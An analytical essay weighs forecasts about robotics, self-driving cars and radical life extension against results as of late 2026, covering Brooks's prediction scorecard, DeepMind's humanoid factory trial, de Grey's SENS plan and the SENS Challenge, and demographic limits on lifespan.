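By late 2026 AI could prove famous theorems, but nobody could buy a robot that would tidy an ordinary house. Hans Moravec described this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

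Moravec argued that people don't notice the effort of seeing and moving because animals have done both for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains very good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even when it takes little computation.

The explanation doesn't predict very well which skills machines will learn first. Vision is far older than mathematics, yet computers learned to recognize objects in photographs in the 2010s, well before they could prove difficult theorems. The supply of training examples may matter more, since the internet holds billions of photographs and pages of text but hardly any record of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup.

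Moravec also predicted in the December 1999 *Scientific American* that robots would have minds roughly equal to a lizard's by 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a person's in 2040. The robots of 2010 would be as big as people and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He based the dates on computing power. By his estimate, a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the human retina, and the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

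The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. One high-end graphics card for video games can now do about 100 trillion calculations a second. But the robots he predicted for 2010 are still not on sale, apart from machines that do a single chore, such as vacuuming. Moravec had assumed that the software would follow once computers were fast enough. He also got the order of developments wrong, since he did not expect robots to learn by rehearsing tasks in simulation until the monkey generation, and developers already train them that way.

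### Driving in traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. A driver turning left across traffic has to interpret oncoming cars, signals, pedestrians and perhaps a police officer all at once. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would let a computer do the same.

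Evidence at the time supported Levy and Murnane. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert, and none got farther than about seven and a half miles. But in October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. The desert had no traffic, so DARPA held its next race, in November 2007, in a mock town where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws among human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. They relied largely on rules that programmers had written, and Levy and Murnane had found such rules hard to imagine.

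Commercial service took much longer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, as UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports. Levy and Murnane were wrong within three years about what a computer could do on a closed course, but someone who relied on them in 2004 when deciding whether to become a truck driver would have been well served for two decades.

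### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has made his doubts easier to check than most skeptics have. He has worked in AI since 1976, ran a robotics laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on January 1, 2018, Brooks (2018) wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to be adopted after someone has proved it can work. He then made predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

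Each prediction uses one or more of these labels:

- "By" a year means that Brooks expects the event to have happened by then.
- "No earlier than" a year means that he expects it not to happen before then.
- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when he will be 95.

The outcomes below come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

| 2018 prediction | Date | Situation in January 2026 |
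|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in five cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere passengers want, in at least part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but people help from a distance |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% |
| Laboratory robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | None |
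| Laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None |
| Robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | A few laboratory robots that do one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Better suction grippers, little progress on jointed fingers |
| Robot understands people as well as a six-year-old does | Not in my lifetime | Open |

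Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

His scoring favors pessimists, though. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who wrote "not before 2050" beside everything in the table would have done almost as well as Brooks without knowing anything about robots. His "by" predictions are riskier and have had more mixed results. He correctly expected a new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, but he also expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, which aren't happening. In *House Cleaning My January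 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks says his forecast that a major city will close a large area to human drivers by 2031 is in grave danger of being wrong, since hardly any city has considered it.

The most disputed result is the taxi service he expected no earlier than 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo has offered something that looks and feels like it in San Francisco since about 2024. But he objects that the industry had promised cars that needed no human help, and Waymo's cars rely on remote workers when they get stuck. He once had to stand in front of a Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery truck with an overhanging load. He thinks the car eventually turned around because a remote worker told it to.

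Brooks is right that remote help matters, because it costs money and the companies don't publish how often they need it. But he applies the standard unevenly. In the mid-2026 update, he agreed to count taxis with remote help toward his forecast for 50 cities, which was unlikely to prove wrong even if they counted. Most passengers would probably say the service he dated to 2032 already exists, even if it doesn't always stop exactly where they want.

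Brooks's forecast about 50 cities is also less certain than it seemed. In January he expected Waymo to expand from five cities to ten during the year, and thought it very unlikely to go from ten to 50 in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 by November. If it triples again in 2027, it will have 45, so Brooks will probably be right, but only narrowly.

Brooks names one big surprise from the eight years after 2018, the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026. He calls that growth rate, 38% a year, very high for any complex technology. He also admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing in AI. The rocket is the more revealing miss, because he claims expertise in how fast companies can deploy complicated machines. Waymo's paid rides have since roughly tripled each year, although fast growth is easier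 from a small base.

### Why hands need touch

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoid robots will remain too dangerous to stand close to unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He also expects the success of self-driving cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and mainly on how often people have to intervene. The other predictions concern quantum computers, language models and new kinds of neural networks.

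"Pathetic" is hard to score, especially since Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly by then. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed a more exact test, a robot Olympics of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. One task is hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, and another is cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Brooks, gives his reasons. Tesla and Figure, which build humanoid robots, had said they would train the robots mainly on video of people using their hands. The companies hoped to repeat the success of programs that learned from huge numbers of examples to recognize speech, label images and write text.

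Brooks argues that those programs relied on methods people had already developed for recording and processing data. In speech recognition, for instance, engineers usually cut the sound signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate each slice into frequency bands before giving it to the program. Their methods grew out of telephone companies' research into what a listener needs to hear. People have similarly spent centuries learning to record language and images for other people. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch, store it and play it back, so there is little suitable data to learn from.

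He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. A video shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press.

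Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most train a robot to choose each action directly from what it senses at that moment. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as grasping a match, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step.

The experiment shows that touch helps a person who has always relied on it, but the woman still lit the match. A machine that never had touch might learn a different method. One reader of the essay pointed out that skeptics once said computers could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things that computers can't see or feel. Brooks himself was astonished when language models succeeded without such experience. The same reader added that nobody has a collection of hand movements anywhere near as large as the text on the internet, and that mistakes matter more in the physical world.

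Another reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors might replace touch. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. So if companies add better sensors instead of relying on video alone, his forecast for 2036 could turn out wrong even if his essay is right.

Brooks also argues that small walking humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones. As with Simon Newcomb's flying machines, doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so its legs carry about eight times as much energy at the same speed. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from full-sized humanoids while they walk. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories can keep robots in separate work areas. The commenter gave 24 months, or until about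 September 2027, as a conservative estimate for making a humanoid safe enough to leave those areas.

Brooks has a financial interest in this debate. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. But he has worked in the field he is dismissing, since his earlier company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies.

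### The robots of late 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. DeepMind tested it with Apptronik, which makes a humanoid robot called Apollo 2, on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required. They succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot test.

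In January, Brooks wrote that many humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work. Apollo 2 later did practical work with five-fingered hands, sorting brackets for cars that customers will drive. Robots have long had trouble picking jumbled parts out of a bin, and Brooks had said that suction grippers were much better at it than any jointed hand.

Laboratory results were less consistent. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists success rates for several tasks and compares them with an earlier model's.

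| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

In the month when Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the world's best robot models failed to sweep up rubbish about half the time. Moravec's paradox still holds, but the earlier model could not do two of the tasks tested at all. Anyone forecasting robots for 2036 has to decide how much weight to give the present failure rate and how much to give the speed of improvement.

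In The Next Web's July article *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's robotics director, Kanishka Rao, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. The factory trial and laboratory scores don't settle whether Brooks is right about touch. To test that, DeepMind would have to train the same robot with and without touch data and compare the results.

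A general-purpose language model also helped to train DeepMind's robots. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon turned scenes filmed with real cameras into thousands of simulated trials, which DeepMind combined with real demonstrations. Brooks mainly complains that current training treats robots like video game characters and ignores the weight and force of real bodies. The factory result suggests that combining simulated and real training was good enough for sorting brackets, but that job tests his complaint much less than helping an elderly person out of bed would.

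### From a trial to a working fleet

A successful trial disproves the claim that a task is impossible. It also gives a rough failure rate, but only for the conditions the developers chose. A robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift with a 96% success rate fails 40 times, so somebody has to stand nearby unless it can correct its own mistakes. Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, which would mean one failure in that shift. Rao expects the remaining 4% of failures to be difficult to eliminate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

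In the same article, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. The case for humanoids depends on having both. If a factory has to retrain the robot for each job and accept lower accuracy when it switches, a cheaper machine built for one job may be the better purchase. The Mercedes-Benz robots had a few weeks of extra training, which is impressively little, but their 96% result on brackets doesn't show how well they would fit a door seal.

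Some problems appear only when there are many machines. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said this had worked well in smaller outages. This time its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A trial with a dozen cars probably would not have revealed the problem, because a few workers could have answered every request.

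In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police who were slowing traffic. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. The company's crash rate per mile has fallen each year since 2023, so its cars can be getting safer overall and still make mistakes that few human drivers would.

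Even a service that works may not be profitable. Waymo's cars completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. However, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks uses self-driving cars to show how long it can take to develop and deploy a technology. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and first rode in one of Google's in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars in the city. When a reader suggested that such delays might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a weak answer, because Waymo's recent growth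 could be evidence that the reader was right.

Humanoids may progress faster than self-driving cars did, because a factory can fence off a robot and stop it without endangering anyone on a public road. But a humanoid has dozens of joints to control, while a car needs only steering, power and brakes, so progress may instead be slower. In his 2025 essay, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Mercedes-Benz could prove him wrong by keeping the robots after the pilot and showing that they save more than they cost, counting the wages of everyone who helps them.

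## Predictions about life extension

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, lived longer than anyone else on record. Nobody else has come within three years of her age. No verified living person was born before August 1909, so her record will stand until at least 2032, even if medicine advances quickly. Testing predictions about life extension sooner requires other measures, and the two sides often have different ones in mind.

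Life expectancy is the average age newborns would reach if this year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches. The rate of aging is how quickly the risk of death rises with age. At the ages when most people die, each extra year raises the risk by about 10%, so it doubles roughly every seven years.

Suppose that half of all people die by the age of 84, and that the risk of death rises 10% a year from the age of 30. Three kinds of medical advance would have very different effects:

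| Change | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Death rates halve at every age from 30 | 91 |
| One treatment at 60 restores the risk of a 30-year-old | 113 |
| Risk rises 5% a year from 30 instead of 10% | 122 |

Medicine has so far worked mainly by lowering death rates, which has added decades to life expectancy but done much less for the very old. Radical life extension would require repairing old bodies or slowing their aging.

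### Repairing the damage

The best-known plan for repair comes from Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who taught himself biology while working at the University of Cambridge. *Time to talk SENS* (2002), which he wrote with several biologists, describes aging in three stages. Metabolism produces toxins as a side effect, the toxins cause damage that the body can't completely clear, and the accumulated damage eventually causes disease. Changing metabolism could postpone disease only modestly, because the toxins are part of how it works. Treating the diseases means fighting damage that keeps growing. De Grey therefore proposed removing the damage before it does serious harm.

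He called the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. It lists seven kinds of damage, each with a proposed remedy.

| Damage | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Lost cells | Replace them with stem cells |
| Harmful cells that refuse to die | Kill them |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes that let cells divide forever |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put backup copies of the genes in the cell's nucleus |
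| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste between cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Links between proteins that stiffen tissue | Break them with drugs |

The repairs wouldn't have to be perfect at first. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argues that a treatment adding 30% to healthy life would give its first users about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop a better one. If progress were fast enough, each improvement would arrive before the previous one wore off.

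A woman of 60 might expect to live another 25 years. If medicine adds three months a year to her remaining life expectancy, she will have about ten years left at 80. If it adds a full year every year, she will still have 25. If it adds more than that, her remaining life expectancy will grow as she gets older, which is what de Grey means by escape velocity.

De Grey also stated the condition in terms of death rates. The risk of death rises about 10% with each year of age, so a person's risk would stay roughly level if death rates at every age fell by 10% a year. A healthy young adult's risk is about one in a thousand a year, and if it stayed at that level, 37% of people would survive another thousand years. He concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

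The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that death rates keep falling at that pace indefinitely. In a review of a book on the economics of longer lives, de Grey complained that it had not considered falls of more than 2% a year. His scenario needs falls of 10% a year. Researchers would also have to repair kinds of damage that nobody has yet seen, because nobody has lived long enough to develop them.

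### The forecasts so far

In 2004 de Grey thought the public would be convinced if researchers took mice that had lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan and trebled the time they had left. He gave this a high probability within ten years if the work received about $100 million a year. IEET, the institute where Mike Treder later worked, published a scenario in which mice treated from the age of two were living to five instead of three by 2015. De Grey expected a comparable result in people to take at least 25 years and possibly 100.

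Aubrey de Grey's earlier predictions were less cautious. *Technology Review*'s 2005 profile, *Do you want to live forever*, reports that he thought he might reach his life-extension goal in as little as 25 years. openDemocracy quotes him as saying that the first person to live to 1,000 "might be 60 already", and his abstract for *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) mentions four-digit lifespans for many people alive at the time. In *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues quote him as saying that every part of the plan should be working in mice within ten years, and might need only another ten to work in people.

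In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people who look after themselves diligently to reach longevity escape velocity by about 2030, when medical progress would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year.

| Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999: life expectancy over 100 by 2019 | About 84 in Japan in 2019 |
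| De Grey: all 13 mitochondrial proteins made from genes in the nucleus of cultured cells by October 2005 | Not achieved |
| De Grey, 2004: remaining life of middle-aged mice trebled within ten years, with enough funding | Not achieved, and the funding didn't arrive |
| De Grey, by 2006: all of SENS working in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years later | Neither achieved |
| De Grey: the first person to reach 1,000 may already be 60 | That person would be in their early eighties |
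| Kurzweil, 2024: escape velocity by about 2030 for diligent people | Open |

The best results in mice fall well short of de Grey's milestone of trebling remaining lifespan, an increase of 200%. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened the remaining lives of middle-aged mice by 28% in males and 38% in females. De Grey can fairly say that nobody gave him $100 million a year, though investors have since put far more than that into other approaches to aging. He also lost a bet against the biochemist Bruce Ames on his prediction about mitochondria, which concerned a task he had considered one of the easier parts of the plan.

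Kurzweil's prediction for 2030 will be hard to check, because remaining life expectancy is itself a forecast. Someone could claim in 2030 that people who are diligent about their health had reached longevity escape velocity, and nobody could disprove it until those people began to die. Death rates would be a better test. If Kurzweil is right, they should be falling by about 10% a year in some identifiable group of older people.

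### Twenty-eight biologists reply

De Grey believed that his colleagues' caution was killing people. *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* (de Grey, 2005), an essay in *EMBO Reports*, argued that politicians would fund research on aging more generously if biologists openly discussed defeating it.

That November, Huber Warner and 27 other biologists of aging answered in the same journal that SENS was scientifically unrealistic. They pointed out that none of its treatments, used alone, had ever extended the life of any organism. They had no objection to trying to slow aging, and many of them had spent their careers on it.

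De Grey's reply, *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005), appeared in the same issue. He compared the 28 signatories to Lord Kelvin, who supposedly declared flying machines impossible in 1895, and accused them of judging an engineering project as if it were a scientific hypothesis. He wrote that Henry Ford never had to warn customers that the separate parts of a car don't move when someone pours burning petrol on them. He also noted that none of the signatories had attended his recent conference, while many of the scientists who declined to sign had.

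The comparison with Ford is clever but incomplete, because Ford could run an engine on a bench before putting it into a car. A biologist can likewise check whether a treatment removes the damage it targets and whether the animal is healthier afterward. One part of SENS has since passed a test of the kind Warner's group wanted. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues reported that regularly killing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but release harmful substances, made mice live about 25% longer. The mice had been genetically engineered to make this possible. In 2020 a drug meant to kill senescent cells in arthritic human knees worked no better than a placebo.

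So the critics were right that evidence was missing in 2005, and de Grey was right that this part of the plan deserved a test. Neither result is much evidence of whether all seven repairs would work together. The next year, Warner argued more calmly that SENS was too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing. De Grey rejected that conclusion in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006), but praised Warner for raising the level of the debate.

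De Grey also had a psychological explanation for the resistance, which he called the "pro-aging trance". In *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007), he argues that people who think aging is inescapable find it comforting to believe that it is good for them. This is a narrower version of the idea that people deny death. He says that defenders of aging then refuse to discuss whether defeating it is feasible because they are sure it would be undesirable, and refuse to discuss whether it is desirable because they are sure it isn't feasible.

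This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that way, and an ethicist who does so has dismissed the subject without examining either question. But it doesn't fit Warner's group, who wanted to postpone aging and gave technical reasons for doubting one way of doing it. De Grey answers that biologists depend on taxpayers who are in the trance, and so have a reason to sound pessimistic. His opponents reply that biologists may also have good reasons for pessimism. He thinks they have none, and as evidence he cites the failure of prominent biologists to explain to neutral experts why defeating aging is infeasible. He was referring to the SENS Challenge, whose judges had reached a conclusion less favorable to him than that suggests.

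### The SENS Challenge

The challenge grew out of *Technology Review*'s 2005 profile of de Grey. Jason Pontin, the magazine's editor, had promised readers that he would find a biologist of aging to take on de Grey's ideas. He admitted that he had failed in the announcement reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*. Several biologists had criticized SENS to him privately, but none would do so in public.

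Pontin thought biologists might be too busy to waste time on something so silly, or might have rejected SENS without studying it. To find out which, he offered $20,000 in July 2005 to any molecular biologist working on aging who could convince independent judges that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation each pledged half the money.

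A critic therefore had to do much more than show that SENS would probably fail, since many ideas that will probably fail still deserve debate. One reader of Fight Aging! thought the standard was so hard to meet that no sensible expert would enter, and suggested that the magazine commission an article instead. Another replied that the magazine had commissioned one, but that the author had backed out shortly before publication.

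The five judges were Rodney Brooks, a roboticist; Anita Goel, who ran a nanotechnology company; Vikram Kumar, a pathologist and entrepreneur; Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer; and Craig Venter, who had led a private project to sequence the human genome. None of them specialized in aging. Three of the five entries met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the challengers responded.

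The strongest entry came from Preston Estep, who ran a biotechnology company, and eight colleagues, including several well-known biologists of aging. Their technical objections concerned particular parts of the plan:

- **Preventing cancer.** Most cancers need an enzyme called telomerase, which rebuilds the caps on the ends of chromosomes so that cells can keep dividing. De Grey wanted to delete the genes for this process throughout the body. Estep and colleagues replied that no method came within several orders of magnitude of editing trillions of cells so precisely. Mice bred without a working version of the enzyme also lived shorter lives and developed more cancers of some kinds.
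- **Digesting waste.** Enzymes powerful enough to break down the waste inside cells might also break down the cells. The body keeps its own digestive enzymes inactive until they reach a place where they can do no harm, and evolution took millions of years to develop those controls.
- **Missing causes.** SENS assumes that mutations in the nucleus matter only when they cause cancer. Estep and colleagues said that the studies de Grey cited for this pointed the other way. If other mutations also contribute to aging, repairing the seven kinds of damage might not lengthen life much.

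They also complained that the plan had no intermediate goals. If treated mice did not live longer, researchers would learn little about which repair had failed.

They devoted much of their entry, however, to arguing that SENS was pseudoscience. They listed 20 warning signs, including an aggressive timeline, celebrity supporters, and a habit of challenging opponents to disprove extraordinary claims. Many of the signs fit de Grey well. But the list has the same weakness as Cegłowski's comparison of AI believers to a cult, because it mostly describes how someone promotes an idea rather than whether the idea is sound. They also wrote that every claim of a cure for aging is pseudoscience for the foreseeable future, which comes close to making SENS pseudoscience by definition.

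The magazine announced the result on July 11, 2006. *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (crabsallover, 2010) is a blog post that reproduces the magazine's account of the ruling. The judges ruled that none of the three eligible entries had met the challenge's criterion or disproved SENS, although they agreed that Estep's was the most eloquent. Myhrvold, writing for all five judges, placed SENS in a "middle ground" of untested ideas that people could reasonably find interesting or doubt. He said he would be surprised if de Grey was right about most of his claims, but that proving SENS false would take more research. Brooks thought that Estep's group had misunderstood how engineers work. Venter wrote that the group hadn't shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's proponents hadn't made a compelling case for it either.

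The magazine nevertheless paid its half of the prize, $10,000, to Estep's group for careful scholarship, and the group gave the money to a charity that funds research on aging.

Estep's group objected to the ruling in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006). They say they deliberately didn't try to prove SENS wrong, because it is extremely difficult to disprove an untested plan that mixes real science with speculation. Their more serious complaint is that the judges hadn't checked de Grey's facts. He had told the judges that in one study of mice, one kind of age-related change in gene activity slowed down in old age. According to Estep, the study's graphs showed it leveling off only in mice with an unusual genetic defect, while in normal mice it kept increasing at every age measured. The judges could have checked this by reading the graphs, but their summary doesn't mention it.

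The judges gave a sensible answer to Pontin's question, but the result depended largely on the question itself, which put the burden of proof on the critics. If the magazine had offered de Grey $20,000 for proving that SENS would work, the same judges would clearly have turned him down. Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result* includes his comment that many observers now thought some of his colleagues had been unwise to denounce SENS so openly. He was right about that, but the ruling did not support his dates or give any reason to think that SENS was likely to succeed.

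Biologists and philosophers still discuss the plan. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a 2025 paper, compares it with a newer and more widely used list of the processes behind aging. The two overlap in several places.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

Demographers have made predictions that are easier to check. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) plotted female life expectancy in the country where it was highest for each year since 1840. That figure rose in nearly a straight line, by about three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000.

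Experts have repeatedly announced ceilings on life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy at just under 65, although women in New Zealand had already passed it. On average, countries broke these ceilings within five years of their publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*.

This is one of the worst forecasting records skeptics have in any field. Still, a critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* objected that Oeppen and Vaupel had treated a biological question as a mathematical one. Later research also found their line was less uniform than it looked. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* describes work by Jacques Vallin and France Meslé, who divided the line into successive segments, each reflecting a different change in health. Saving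 a baby can add 80 years to a life, while saving an 85-year-old may add six, so once most babies survive, life expectancy can keep rising at the same pace only with far larger reductions in deaths among the old.

S. Jay Olshansky, who helped organize the 2002 statement against anti-aging products, built his forecast on this point. In 1990 he and two colleagues calculated how far American death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach various levels. A life expectancy of 85 would require death rates to fall by 55% at every age, so they thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would ever exceed 85. They added that people aged 50 should not expect more than another 35 years without a breakthrough in controlling aging. Oeppen and Vaupel pointed out that Japanese women passed this 35-year limit in 1996.

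The predicted limit of 85 years has been much more accurate. It applied to men and women together, and their combined life expectancy in Japan is still about 84. Hong Kong has only just passed 85, more than three decades after the forecast, and the United States is at about 79.

Oeppen and Vaupel's linear trend no longer fits the data. It implied that women's life expectancy in the leading country would reach about 90 by 2024. In Japan it had reached 87.1, after rising by about a tenth of a year annually since 2000, and in Hong Kong it was only about a year higher. Japan was already almost two years below the trend in 2019, so Covid-19 doesn't explain the gap.

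In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very long-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless researchers could markedly slow aging. For life expectancy to reach 100, more than half the population would have to live that long.

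"Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century" defines radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years a decade, roughly what the best countries achieved in the twentieth century. De Grey means something far more extreme. The paper's conclusion also makes an exception for treatments that slow aging, which are what he proposes to develop. Its data show that ordinary medicine is producing diminishing returns, which de Grey would accept. The data are therefore better evidence against Kurzweil's prediction for 2019, and against the expectation that past trends will lead to escape velocity, than against de Grey's proposal.

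James Vaupel did not support de Grey either. In 2004, *In Methuselah's Mould* quoted him as saying that life expectancy could reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". At Japan's recent rate of increase, reaching even 100 would take more than a century.

Maximum lifespan is harder to study because so few people get near it. Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits* reports that the demographer John Wilmoth and his colleagues found that the oldest Swedes' age at death had risen since 1861. Wilmoth called the supposed limit of 115 or 120 years a legend created by scientists quoting each other. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* finds that, in worldwide records, the age of the oldest person to die each year has declined since 1995, but the decline disappears when Calment alone is removed from the data, which makes it weak evidence of a limit.

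Life expectancy has risen little for people who are already very old. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) puts the average remaining life of 100-year-olds worldwide at 1.1 years in 1950, and finds little progress since. But Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that doctors have treated diseases one at a time and haven't yet tried to slow aging in people. Drugs and genetic changes that slow aging in animals also raise their maximum lifespan. The human data can't rule out the same effect in people, because they describe people who never had such a treatment.

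### A bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each of them put $150 into an investment fund. If anyone reaches 150 by 2150 and is still of sound mind, Austad's heirs will get the money. Otherwise it will go to Olshansky's. The original $300 would grow to almost $500 million by then at 10% a year. They doubled their stakes in 2016.

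Austad is betting on new treatments, not ordinary luck. About half of the people who reach 110 die within a year, and the risk seems to stay at least that high afterward. At that rate, a person of 110 has about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. The date Austad chose leaves plenty of time for treatments to be developed. The person who reaches 150 must have been born before 2000, so a treatment that arrived in 2070 could still reach the youngest candidates at about 71.

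The bet has a clear date and a clear result, unlike most predictions in this field. But a single 150-year-old would prove Olshansky wrong about maximum lifespan, even if everyone else still died at 85.

### What current trials can prove

Some of the treatments Austad had in mind are now reaching people. Partial cellular reprogramming is the most ambitious. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that switching on four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Switching on some of these genes briefly seems to make a cell behave as if it were younger without changing its type. In 2024 researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that the technique had extended the remaining lives of very old mice from about nine weeks to 18.

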